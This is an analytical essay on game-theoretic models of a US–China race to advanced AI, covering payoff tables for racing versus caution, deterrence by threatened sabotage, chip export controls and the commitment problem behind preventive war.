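| 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 3.4 | 5 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 1.4 | 3 |
| 16 | 6 | −8.4 | −11.6 | −10 |

Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first by 0.2, whatever its rival does. Being first is worth 8 more than being second, so accelerating is worth 1.6 before counting the danger. In general, this value is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if it is more than *c*, and in a coordination game if it is less.

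The payoffs also show how much trust a country needs. Accelerating always brings the gain of 1.6, but it adds the cost *c* only if the rival is cautious, because otherwise the danger is already there. If *p* is the probability that the rival is cautious, caution therefore pays when *pc* is at least 1.6, or in general when

*p* ≥ (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)/*c*.

When the loss is 3, a country should be cautious if it thinks its rival is at least 53 percent likely to be cautious too, and that threshold falls to 10 percent when the loss is 16.

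Sharing the gains also lowers the required trust. If the leader's promises raise *B* from 2 to 6, acceleration is worth only 0.8, and at a cost of 3 the required trust falls to 27 percent. A government that wants a cautious rival can therefore promise it a share of the gains while also making it more afraid of the danger.

If a decisive advantage is less likely, a country gains less by being first, but its rival also has less reason to start a preventive war. These effects can cancel out in the formula. If *A* − *B* and *c* both fall by half, the required trust doesn't change. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that the political scientist James Fearon believes countermeasures could protect nuclear arsenals even from superintelligence. If he is right, there is less reason to race, but Katzke and Futerman's warning about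 war is also weaker. The case for restraint is stronger when it relies on dangers that don't require anyone to achieve dominance, such as accidents and misuse.

Mutual acceleration stays stable however large *c* is. Even when *c* is 16, a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets −10 by doing the same and −11.6 by staying cautious. Because racing is a rational response to a rival that seems likely to race, two governments can't tell which equilibrium to expect just from knowing that both are rational. This weakens Katzke and Futerman's suggestion that such knowledge could let them trust each other.

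This result depends on the assumption that a second reckless country adds no danger. Abraham and colleagues say future work could change that assumption. Suppose the danger from one reckless country lowers each country's payoff by 3, and the danger from two lowers it by 5. A country that joins its rival in accelerating still gains 1.6, but it now loses 2 from the added danger, so it does better to stay cautious. A second project probably does add danger if any careless developer could cause a catastrophe, but it adds less if the danger comes almost entirely from whichever country finishes first.

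Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to do so. They argue instead that no rival is certain to race, and that racing makes a rival more likely to follow. This is a good reason not to start a race, but it offers little guidance to a government that believes its rival has already started one.

### Danger over several rounds

Governments can revise their policies as AI develops, so Abraham and colleagues also study a game with multiple rounds. Each round brings either AGI, which ends the game, or incremental progress, which gives a smaller interim return. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, mutual caution is stable when its interim return exceeds the return from accelerating alone by enough to offset whatever a country would gain, after accounting for the danger, by accelerating in a round that brings AGI.

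The required margin is small while AGI seems far away. At a cost of 1, acceleration is worth a net 0.6 if AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, caution has to yield only about 0.07 more per round than accelerating alone. At 50 percent, the margin rises to 0.6. Even the smaller margin may be hard to reach, because a country that accelerates alone might sell better products in the meantime.

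Caution is easier to sustain if the countries can respond to each other. Suppose that one breach ends cooperation for good, as in the repeated dilemma earlier. If AGI is distant enough, caution then holds as long as joint caution brings higher returns in the meantime than joint acceleration. Caution can hold even without interim returns, because a country that breaks the agreement keeps its head start only until its rival responds, while the danger lasts until AGI arrives. At a cost of 1, which produces a prisoner's dilemma in a single round, the agreement holds if the chance of AGI arriving before the rival can respond is below 62.5 percent.

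Repetition doesn't always help cooperation, however. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China in a game where each does best by sabotaging the other, although cooperation would bring the most growth. Repeated play, powerful new weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike all make this rivalry less stable. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control. These dangers make cooperation possible, as repetition does in the earlier RAND report.

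### Leaders and laggards

The same danger can also affect a leader and a laggard differently. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, models two states that can each pause to make their systems as safe as possible or race with ordinary precautions. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If there is one, each state loses *C*. The chance that the winner causes a catastrophe is 15 percent if it raced and zero if it paused. A pausing state is slower but can still win, so pausing is closer to careful development than to a complete halt.

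There are four possible outcomes. In "Safe Harmony" both states pause, and in "Preemption" both race. In "Trust" they face a coordination game, so mutual pausing and mutual racing are both stable. In "Subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races. The next table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all contest (*W* = 1), in which luck plays a fairly small part, to show which outcome follows from each value of *C*. Racing against a pausing rival is worth 0.15 on the scale that measures the lead.

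| Leader's advantage | Both race | Trust needed | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

Evenly matched states can pause together once a catastrophe would be 1.6 times as bad for them as a safe win would be good. But a mutual race remains stable until a catastrophe would be 8.9 times as bad, because a state that pauses while an equal rival races cuts its own chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent and lowers the risk of catastrophe only from 15 to about 12 percent.

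A modest lead narrows this gap. With a lead of 0.1, the leader is willing to pause alone once *C* passes 4.3, and the laggard then prefers to pause as well. With a larger lead of 0.2, a leader that pauses alone still has a 62 percent chance of winning, so it is willing to pause at a lower level of danger. But the laggard may not be frightened enough at that level to pause too, because racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent.

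Other conditions also move these boundaries. For evenly matched states, if the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, a joint pause becomes possible once the cost reaches 0.8, and a joint race becomes unstable once it reaches 5.9. Doubling the paper's measure of technological uncertainty instead lowers these thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2. The paper describes this measure as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but its formulas always produce a winner, so the measure works more like the amount of luck in the contest.

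The 15 percent risk is an assumption, loosely based on surveys in which many AI researchers gave at least a 10 percent chance to extremely bad outcomes. The results depend heavily on it. If racing carried a 5 percent risk, and a correspondingly smaller gain in speed, evenly matched states could pause together only when a catastrophe would be at least 2.9 times as bad as a safe win is good. Assuming that pausing removes all risk is also optimistic, since even a careful developer can make mistakes.

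### When governments judge the danger differently

Governments act on the danger they perceive, which may differ greatly between them. In the RAND model, *c* can stand for the expected loss from a disaster, meaning its probability multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose each country would lose 20 in a disaster, twice the value of winning. A government that thinks acceleration carries a 15 percent risk has an expected loss of 3 and faces a coordination game, while one that puts the risk at 5 percent has an expected loss of 1 and faces a prisoner's dilemma. The dividing line is 8 percent, well within the range of informed opinion.

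If only one government is worried, its fear doesn't produce restraint. The unworried government accelerates whatever its rival does. The worried one expects this, and in the RAND model it then does better to accelerate too, even if it puts the cost at 16. Two worried governments can also end up racing. At a cost of 16, each will hold back if it thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance that its rival will be cautious. But if each is 95 percent sure that the other dismisses the danger and will accelerate, both will race. Abraham and colleagues therefore want countries to establish common knowledge of the risks, so that each knows the other is worried and knows that the other can see its own worry.

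Rendall and colleagues support the argument from shared danger but see several obstacles to it. Policymakers have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define something people can't yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues answer that a danger can be hard to imagine without being improbable. Biological warfare, for example, would have been hard to imagine before people knew about viruses. They also point out that well-meaning developers will disagree about what is safe, which could leave the outcome to the least cautious of them.

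Better information won't align rivals who understand the technology's danger but accept it because they fear each other more. Rendall and colleagues repeat a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind seemed unacceptable. In the RAND model, such officials would assign a very low value to *B*, the payoff for second place. If they set it at −10 instead of 2, acceleration is worth 4, and a shared cost of 3 no longer gets them out of a prisoner's dilemma.

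*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that polls, expert statements and new safety institutes show that people increasingly see advanced AI as dangerous. But the polls it cites are American, so they are weak evidence of how China's leaders would weigh losing control of AI against losing the race to the United States.

Beliefs about a rival's intentions matter as much as beliefs about the technology. Rendall and colleagues find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and note that much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies with an interest in it. They also cite Washington's decisions to let Nvidia sell some advanced chips to China as evidence that it has not consistently acted as if it were racing. China could still be racing in secret. But if Rendall and colleagues are right about Beijing, American officials who assume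 China is racing are underestimating *p*, and accelerating in response would give China a reason to start.

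## The case for deterring or outpacing rivals instead

A government that misjudges its rival's intentions may be unable to recover from the mistake, so some strategists would rather limit the rival's capabilities than rely on its goals. They would build a lead large enough to dictate terms, withhold the chips a rival needs, or threaten to disable any project that comes too close to dominance. Most of them also want a settlement and expect this pressure to produce one.

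### A commanding lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should hold a lead over China in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He wrote that superintelligence would give a country billions of automated scientists and engineers, and that those who had it would "wield complete dominance" over everyone else. He thought China was still in contention and feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule permanent. If he is right, waiting to learn whether Beijing's goals are compatible with Washington's would be reckless, because nobody could undo a mistake.

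He also thought a lead would help with safety. The leader could use part of its lead for extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. The race models described earlier partly support this, since a longer lead gives the leader more room to be careful.

Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that an "entente" of democracies take the lead in AI and offer autocracies a deal. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* (Corr, 2025) explains that the democracies would share AI's benefits in return for nonaggression. AI would then defeat censorship and improve education until the Chinese people achieved democratic reforms themselves. On that reading, the settlement might benefit most people in China, but it would threaten the Communist Party, whose leaders would have to agree to it.

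Amodei has since emphasized the danger more. In January 2026 he wrote that humanity was about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz judged that essay entirely consistent with Amodei's earlier views in *On The Adolescence of Technology*. By November, however, Amodei wanted to coordinate with China on safety during the race instead of offering terms after winning it. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (Dubach, 2026) still cites an interview in which Aschenbrenner said the stakes included "whether liberal democracy survives, whether the CCP survives".

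The plan is weakest before the leader has won. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war, and would then either give in to intimidation or lose its government without unacceptable harm. They also doubt that the current Trump administration would use a lead to improve safety. *The AGI Entente Delusion*, by the physicist Max Tegmark, calls the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests.

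Some advocates of deterrence agree. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that satellites would easily spot a huge American project, and that China would respond as it neared completion. The project's research would also be hard to keep secret. Aschenbrenner warned that crucial breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months unless American companies improved their security, according to Axios's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Hendrycks and colleagues think that keeping out a superpower's spies could take years and drive away the many Chinese researchers on whom American companies depend.

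### Denial through chip controls

Export controls are the form of suppression that Washington already uses. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that chips are an attractive target because computing power tracks AI performance closely, and because chips are physical objects that few companies can make, whereas ideas and data are hard to contain. A government can deny chips to a rival without knowing its intentions or getting its consent. But the strategy assumes that the rival cannot soon make or smuggle enough chips of its own, and that computing power will remain decisive.

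Amodei is among the firmest supporters of chip export controls. At Davos in January 2026 he compared selling advanced Nvidia chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to TBPN's *Dario Amodei at Davos* (2026). He was objecting to a reported plan to allow exports of chips only one generation behind the best.

Hendrycks and colleagues, by contrast, want controls mainly to keep chips away from terrorists and small pariah states, and they hope that China would guard its own chips for the same purpose. They cite as precedent the American program that helped secure Russia's nuclear and chemical materials after the Soviet collapse. Under this approach, the United States and China would be partners. But the same licenses and inspections would also catch chips headed to China, a case the paper discusses, so Beijing could reasonably suspect that it was a target too.

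How much the controls slow China is an empirical question. Even if they work, they don't lead to a settlement by themselves. They give a leader time to negotiate, improve safety or pull further ahead, and the rival can't be sure which the leader intends. Controls are also hard to reconcile with an offer to share AI's benefits, a tension Amodei discussed in a ChinaTalk interview after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model.

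### Deterrence by threatened disablement

Hendrycks and colleagues favor preventing an AI monopoly over trying to win one. They propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, named after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which any state that bids for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the project, covertly at first and by open attack if that fails. Rivals have reason to do this whether or not the state can control its AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would let the state dominate the others.

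Deterrence through the threat of sabotage assumes that rivals want to survive and can see and disrupt what others are building, but it doesn't require them to trust one another. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a voluntary pause would work, because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody could verify compliance. They think fear of sabotage can restrain states without a long negotiation, provided each side knows the other is ready to act.

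To deter racing, the threat of sabotage must be reliable enough to make racing worth less than restraint. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, racing alone is worth 5 and mutual restraint is worth 3. Let *q* be the chance that sabotage stops the racer, and suppose that a stopped racer gets 0 because it has lost time and money while its rival carried on. Racing is then worth 5(1 − *q*), which is less than 3 once *q* exceeds 40 percent. A rival that is 60 percent likely to act, with a 60 percent chance of success, has only a 36 percent chance of stopping the racer, which is too low to deter it. If the prize rises from 5 to 9, sabotage must succeed more than two-thirds of the time. If sabotage merely returned the racer to 3, only a certain threat could deter it, because a stopped racer would be no worse off than under mutual restraint.

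Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep their AI projects vulnerable, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972. They also recommend clear escalation steps, data centers far from cities, and inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and hope that as AI makes countries richer, interdependence will bring détente. States would then develop superintelligence slowly under joint supervision and negotiate how to share the benefits. Aligned interests also matter in this plan, but only at this later stage.

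Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider deterrence promising but expect it to slow AI progress, not stop it permanently. They warn that if projects became hard to sabotage, missile strikes would be the only threat left, which would make the standoff dangerously unstable. A rival may also not want to make the threat. China, for example, might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work and then copy them, in which case sabotage would be counterproductive. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either nuclear power going to war over seemingly harmless research, though they think war would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly.

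### The security dilemma

All three strategies can run into the security dilemma, in which a rival responds to one side's precautions and both end up less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage over defense and nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI fits the second condition well because the same systems serve civilian and military purposes. An underground data center might be protection against sabotage or the start of a bid for dominance that no rival could stop.

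*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that adversaries could accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid an existential threat to their sovereignty. If so, America could provoke the attack it fears by seeking a lead in AI to protect itself. Chip controls have already had a milder effect by diverting the 2024 talks in Switzerland from AI safety.

In the Armstrong model, suppressing a rival can raise the risk of disaster if it also increases the rival's enmity. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and the runner-up's enmity is 0.4, which gives a 50 percent risk. If export controls double the lead and enmity stays the same, the risk falls to zero. If the controls also double enmity to 0.8, the risk returns to 50 percent, and if they raise enmity to 1, it reaches 60 percent. A longer lead therefore makes the race safer only if it grows proportionally more than the rival's enmity. The model leaves out preventive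 attack, which would make added enmity more dangerous.

Supporters of suppression reply that the rivalry already exists and that restraint won't end it. Aschenbrenner thinks the free world's survival is at stake whether or not America provokes anyone. Hendrycks and colleagues share the critics' worry about a bid for monopoly. But they argue that superpowers will never accept a large disadvantage in AI and will make threats to prevent one, so it is better to organize those threats than to ignore them. They propose inspections and mutual vulnerability partly to make deterrence less alarming.

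In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps defends speed on different grounds. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when states can't tell how capable their rivals are, and that a faster, more transparent race could shorten it. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, answers in the same volume that speed makes developers cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument also depends on transparency, which racing states have good reasons to avoid.

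The argument that rivalry already exists is strongest if the rival would race regardless, because suppressing the rival would then lose little goodwill. The argument is much weaker if the rival is undecided, as China may still be.

### Protecting, threatening and reassuring

A government can combine pressure with inducements. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND describes three ways to discourage a rival from attacking an AI project. A government can *protect and preempt*, by making an attack less likely to succeed or weakening the rival's ability to launch one. It can *threaten and respond*, by promising retaliation. Or it can *reassure and reward*, by making not attacking more attractive to the rival.

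Protection, threats and reassurance each change a different part of a rival's decision about whether to attack. Suppose an attack has a 50 percent chance of success, success is worth 10 to the rival, and attacking brings losses of 2 either way. Attacking is then worth 3 on average, so the rival attacks if peace is worth 0. To remove the gain from attacking, protection alone would have to cut the chance of success to 20 percent, threats alone would have to raise the losses to 5, and reassurance alone would have to make peace worth 3. Much smaller changes are enough when they are combined. With a 40 percent chance of success, losses of 3 and a peace worth 1, the rival no longer gains by attacking.

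Each approach also has weaknesses. Protection is expensive and may leave gaps elsewhere. Threats work poorly against covert attacks because an even chance of exposure halves the expected punishment. Rewards need to be credible too, and Mueller thinks they work best when they continue only as long as the recipient behaves well. He cites Japan in 1941 as a reminder that a desperate state may start a disastrous war if the alternative looks worse.

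The approaches can undermine one another. A country can't fully protect its data centers and also leave them vulnerable to reassure a rival. Sharing technology may reduce suspicion but also improve the rival's ability to attack. Mueller therefore favors measures with few of these side effects, such as backup capacity and better ways to identify who carried out an attack. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) build a strategy around resilience. It aims neither to win the race nor to slow it, and it conflicts directly with the deliberate vulnerability that Hendrycks and colleagues want.

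Mueller also advises a leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its military. A rival that believes the leader will gain an advantage may attack even if the advantage never arrives. By that standard, Aschenbrenner's talk of "complete dominance" is risky as public strategy, even if accurate.

### Coercive cooperation

Eric Drexler, whose case for shared abundance appeared earlier, proposes in *Coercive Cooperation* (2025) that a country pressure its rival toward an outcome that would benefit both sides. He represents the choice with these stylized payoffs, where question marks stand for deep uncertainty.

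| | Rival cooperates | Rival seeks dominance |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 95, 95 | −100, 100 |
| **Seek dominance** | 100, −100 | ±100?, ±100? |

Cooperation here means that both sides build reliable defenses and let each other verify them. Drexler argues that governments think this is technically impossible, so they don't choose it. No state will volunteer to be dominated, so competition looks like the only realistic option. Military institutions organized around winning, and fear that a rival would exploit any concession, make it harder to change course.

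Drexler says that well-informed states with confidence in each other would cooperate, but this doesn't follow from his numbers alone. If mutual competition has an average value of 0, each state does better by seeking dominance whatever its rival does, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Verification and strong defenses could change that. Suppose a surprise bid against a cooperative rival succeeds with probability *r* and otherwise leads to mutual competition. The bid is worth 100*r*, so cooperating with a cooperative rival is better if *r* is below 95 percent. The dilemma becomes a coordination game, in which a country should cooperate if it thinks the probability that its rival will cooperate is at least *r*/0.95. That threshold is 53 percent if half of surprise bids succeed, but only 11 percent if a tenth do. Drexler admits that his figures may understate the pleasure of defeating an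 enemy. If dominance were worth 200, cooperating with a cooperative rival would be better only if a bid failed more than half the time.

Drexler prefers to press a reluctant rival with warnings about the dangers of an arms race rather than with threats, because warnings are more credible and less provocative. He takes this distinction from the economist Thomas Schelling. A threat commits a country to a punishment it might prefer not to carry out when the time comes, while a warning describes what the country would do anyway. "If you attack our homeland, we'll defend ourselves" is a warning. A promise to use nuclear weapons in response to an attack on an ally is a threat, and the rival may doubt it.

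Under his payoffs, "we will compete if you do" is a warning, because a country that kept cooperating while its rival competed would get −100. A state's statement that it will sabotage a rival is harder to classify. It is a warning if the state would prefer a dangerous confrontation to the rival's success, and a threat if the state would back down.

A country under pressure may not be able to tell whether its rival wants mutual security or dominance, because a rival that wanted dominance would also arm itself, call its weapons a natural response and insist that its terms were good for everyone. Drexler adds that a rival that understands mutual security is feasible but rejects it may be revealing hostile intent. That inference is safe only if distrust is unlikely to explain the refusal. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the rival is hostile, and that a hostile rival would refuse nine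 times in ten while a peaceful but suspicious one would refuse six times in ten. A refusal would then raise the chance of hostility only to 39 percent. If good verification reduced peaceful refusals to one in ten, a refusal would raise it to 79 percent.

A state that coerces its rivals gives better evidence of its aims when it does things that a state seeking dominance would avoid. It could accept the same limits it demands, open its own projects to inspection first, and specify what would end the pressure. Current chip policy does poorly on the last of these, with controls tightening even as the two governments promise more cooperation. Beijing has little reason to see the controls as pressure toward a shared settlement if they would stay in place whatever it agreed to.

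## The case that aligned interests do not last

A country that wants a fair settlement today may be unable to assure its rival that it will still want one in five years. Sceptics accept that the United States and China, or two AI companies, could both gain by cooperating now, but they worry about what happens after one of them pulls ahead, changes leaders or no longer needs the other.

### The commitment problem

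In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why rational states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. His answer was that states bluff about their strength and resolve, and that the commitment problem can cause war even between states that understand each other perfectly and would both prefer peace.

Suppose two sides divide a prize worth 100 in each of five periods. Either can fight once to decide who gets everything from then on, and each side loses 10 if they fight. In the first period they are evenly matched. After that, one side's chance of winning falls to 20 percent.

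If the declining side fights at once, it has an even chance of winning 500, so fighting is worth 250 − 10 = 240. If it waits, fighting in the second period will be worth only 20 percent of 400, minus 10, or 70. The rising side can then offer a total of 70 over the remaining four periods, and the declining side will have no better option. So even if the rising side hands over the whole 100 in the first period, peace is worth only 170 to the declining side.

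The rising side could offer slightly more, but it can't credibly promise to settle for less than the 310 it could get by fighting in the second period. That leaves at most 90 for the declining side, or 190 altogether, which is still 50 too little.

Both sides would gain from a binding deal to split equally in every period, which would give each of them 250, compared with 240 from fighting. But the rising side will do better by breaking that deal once it is stronger, and both know this in advance. The declining side therefore attacks, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked later, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept.

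According to Powell's general test in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), bargaining fails when the rising side's position improves from one period to the next by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In one example, the rising side could secure 240 by fighting in the first period or 310 by fighting in the second, an improvement of 70, while avoiding war saves only 20. The test also covers disputes over sources of power. Fearon's example is Finland, which in 1939 refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it thought Stalin would use them to press for more.

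A promise to share the gains of advanced AI has the same weakness. A rival can sabotage a leading country's project or race against it before the country builds superintelligence, but may have little to bargain with afterward. So the rival will value a promise of half the gains at what it expects to be able to extract later, which may be far less. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state reaches superintelligence.

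Larger gains can make this worse because more of the total value then comes after power shifts. If each of the last four periods is worth 1,000 instead of 100, fighting in the first period is worth 2,040 to the declining side, while the best credible offer is 910. The result depends on what a fight would destroy, as in Drexler's case for abundance. If a fight would prevent the expansion altogether, fighting would still be worth only 240, and peace would be the better choice. A leader with a thousandfold gain might also care too little about the last half of it to break a promise, but the rival would have to believe this before power shifted.

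Openness doesn't solve the problem either. Evidence that a rival is sincere makes cooperation easier in a trust dilemma, but here a rival who is sincere now can still have good reason to act differently later. Knowing more can even make war more likely. Powell observes that Britain went to war with Hitler after becoming more confident that it could not accept what he wanted.

Some historical evidence supports the sceptics. The historian A. J. P. Taylor, whom Fearon quotes, thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. In 1914 German leaders feared Russia's growing military power, and Russia could not credibly promise to restrain itself in the Balkans once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear was enough to cause the First World War, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but he thinks the fear made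 them more willing to risk war.

Deterrence can also fail without a shift in power if it costs too much. Suppose the two sides in the example stay evenly matched, and the winner of a fight no longer needs to arm. Fighting is worth 240, and sharing peacefully is worth 250 minus five periods of military spending, so fighting is better if a side spends more than 2 per period. Powell cites a 1953 letter in which President Eisenhower worried that the endless cost of deterring the Soviet Union might drive America to war or dictatorship. The United States never launched that war, even as its nuclear advantage shrank, so an expected decline doesn't always lead to an attack.

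### Relative gains

An actor that cares about relative gains may reject a profitable deal because its rival would profit more. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993) debated how often this prevents cooperation. Grieco argued that it often does, defending the realist view, which emphasizes competition for power between states.

Suppose a deal gives one country a gain of 10 and another a gain of 6, and each values the deal at its own gain minus *r* times the other's. The country that gains 6 will refuse if *r* is above 0.6. If *r* is 1, each country cares only about the gap between them, and no deal can leave both better off.

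Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, agrees that relative gains impede cooperation between two actors, but finds that they matter much less if the actors didn't already face a prisoner's dilemma. The RAND race game described earlier shows how a shared danger can help cooperation. If acceleration causes a shared harm of 3, a country facing a cautious rival still prefers caution as long as *r* is at most 0.30. If the harm is 16, that limit rises to 0.82, because a country that cares about its rank also cares about surviving.

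Snidal also finds that relative gains matter less when there are more than two competitors. Suppose two of five countries make a deal that gives one a gain of 6 and the other a gain of 10, while the remaining three gain nothing. The country that gains 6 compares itself with the average of the other four, which is 2.5, so the deal puts it 3.5 ahead. If it refused, its partner could make the deal with another country and leave it behind.

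Grieco objected that Snidal's result rests on assumptions that avoid the realist argument. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System*, contends that analyses of adding more states depend on two inaccurate assumptions. Snidal's result also gives little reassurance if Washington and Beijing each see only the other as a serious rival, since gains for Britain or Japan then hardly affect their calculations. It fits the AI companies better, because several compete near the frontier.

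Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traces states' concern about relative gains to the constraints they face, not to their preferences. A government that wants only prosperity still has to worry about a rival's larger gain if the rival can use it to coerce that government. Otherwise, it can accept the rival gaining more. Grieco considered this model constructive but thought it left out other reasons for caring about relative gains. The desire for status may be one.

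### New leaders and new goals

The worked example assumes that neither side's goals ever change. In practice, the leader who makes a promise may not be the one who has to keep it. Suppose two governments in the repeated dilemma described earlier put a weight of 0.6 on the next round, and cooperation needs a weight of at least 0.5. If there is more than a one-in-six chance each round that a new leader on either side will end the agreement, the effective weight falls below 0.5. The current leaders then do better by defecting now, even if both would have kept the agreement. If a round lasts a year, a 50 percent chance that a new leader ends the agreement within any four-year period comes to about 16 percent a year, just below the one-in-six threshold.

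Leaders may also benefit from conflict when their countries don't. In Powell's model of domestic politics, the faction in power decides whether to fight, and fighting can improve its chances of staying in office. Suppose a country has a 60 percent chance of winning a war that would destroy 20 percent of the prize. The faction in power gets 90 percent of whatever the country wins, and the opposition gets the rest. The ruling faction has a 50 percent chance of keeping power if the country settles, and a 90 percent chance if it wins the war.

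The country as a whole would gain from any settlement that gave it more than 48 percent of the prize. But its rulers would insist on about 79 percent, and the rival would rather fight than concede more than 68 percent, so the two countries go to war over a prize they could have shared. A government whose popularity depends on beating China, or a Chinese leadership whose standing depends on resisting America, could reject an AI agreement for the same reason.

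Katzke and Futerman warned that the people who control a superintelligence might also seize power in their own country. Fearon, in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, cites a similar warning about leaders with an AI workforce loyal only to them. Even a rival that trusts the present American government therefore can't know who would control an American superintelligence.

Companies can change direction even faster. Owners can sell them, boards can replace their chief executives, and investors can demand higher returns. But a company's contracts usually survive such changes, so a lawful and specific promise can still bind the company after the people who made it have left.

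### How far power could shift

The commitment problem depends on a large and rapid shift in power. In the worked example, peace is possible if the declining side's later chance of winning is at least 37.5 percent, or at least 32.5 percent if the rising side offers as much as it credibly can.

In a 2025 chapter, Fearon argues that advanced AI will not let one nuclear state dominate another. To escape nuclear retaliation, a country would need either a reliable way to destroy all of its rival's weapons at once or a nearly perfect defense. A disarming strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stockpiles at the same time. Thousands of steps would have to work, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. The weaker state could add decoys, move its weapons at random and isolate its command systems from outside networks.

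Fearon thinks defense is even harder. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state that feared a perfect missile shield could smuggle small nuclear devices into its rival's territory. He notes that Russia has been developing a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

Economic growth wouldn't necessarily overcome this. North Korea has about 2 percent of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade, and the United States has failed to coerce it into giving them up. Fearon compares conflicts between nuclear states to auctions, in which the side willing to run the greater risk can win even with a weaker army. Since a state usually cares more about its own survival than its rival cares about conquering it, the weaker side keeps a strong position on matters vital to it.

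In Powell's model, the more destructive a war would be, the larger the shift in power needed to cause it. In a version where war destroys a fraction *d* of everything at stake, very patient states fight if one side's chance of winning will shift by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). That threshold is just over 5 percentage points if war destroys 5 percent, and 25 points if it destroys 20 percent. If war destroys half or more, no shift is large enough, at least when the stronger side later shares as generously as it credibly can.

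States can oppose each other without starting a nuclear war. A cyberattack on a data center destroys much less, so a declining state might launch one in response to a much smaller expected shift in power.

Fearon also accepts that AI could weaken existing nuclear forces for a time, and that the race to restore them could be dangerous. An advantage in cyberattack could help one side's conventional forces before the other side adapted, perhaps in a fight over Taiwan. He makes an exception for AI that could brainwash or extort a country's leaders, because he doesn't know what defense would work.

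A mistaken belief in an advantage could also prompt an attack, as Mueller warned. Fearon thinks a leader with such a belief would still be unlikely to plan a nuclear first strike, and he worries more about mutual fear during a crisis. He argues that no one could be confident a disarming strike would succeed. That is a good reason for a leader not to attempt one, but it is less reassuring to the potential target, whose leaders can't be sure their rival has understood it.

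Even if Fearon is right, nuclear weapons can't enforce a promise to share AI's benefits. China could use them to deter an invasion, but it couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over a missed payment. Nuclear vulnerability therefore makes China less likely to lose its independence if the promise is broken, but it doesn't make the promise much more reliable. It also doesn't limit shifts in power between companies.

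### Alternatives to promises

Rivals can sometimes solve the commitment problem by exchanging benefits as power shifts. Suppose the declining side's chance of winning falls by 10 percentage points at a time instead of 30 at once. The rising side can then keep the peace with the following payments.

| Period | Declining side's chance of winning | Value of fighting from then on | Payment needed that period |
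|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 240 | 90 |
| 2 | 40% | 150 | 70 |
| 3 | 30% | 80 | 50 |
| 4 | 20% | 30 | 20 |
| 5 | 20% | 10 | 10 |

The payments total 240, which is what the declining side would get by fighting at once. The rising side keeps 260, 20 more than it would get from a war. Neither has to trust the other, because the declining side could still fight for the rest if a payment stopped.

Gradual exchange works if AI changes the balance of power slowly. But if Katzke and Futerman are right that a decisive advantage would require a sudden jump, it would fail when rivals need it most.

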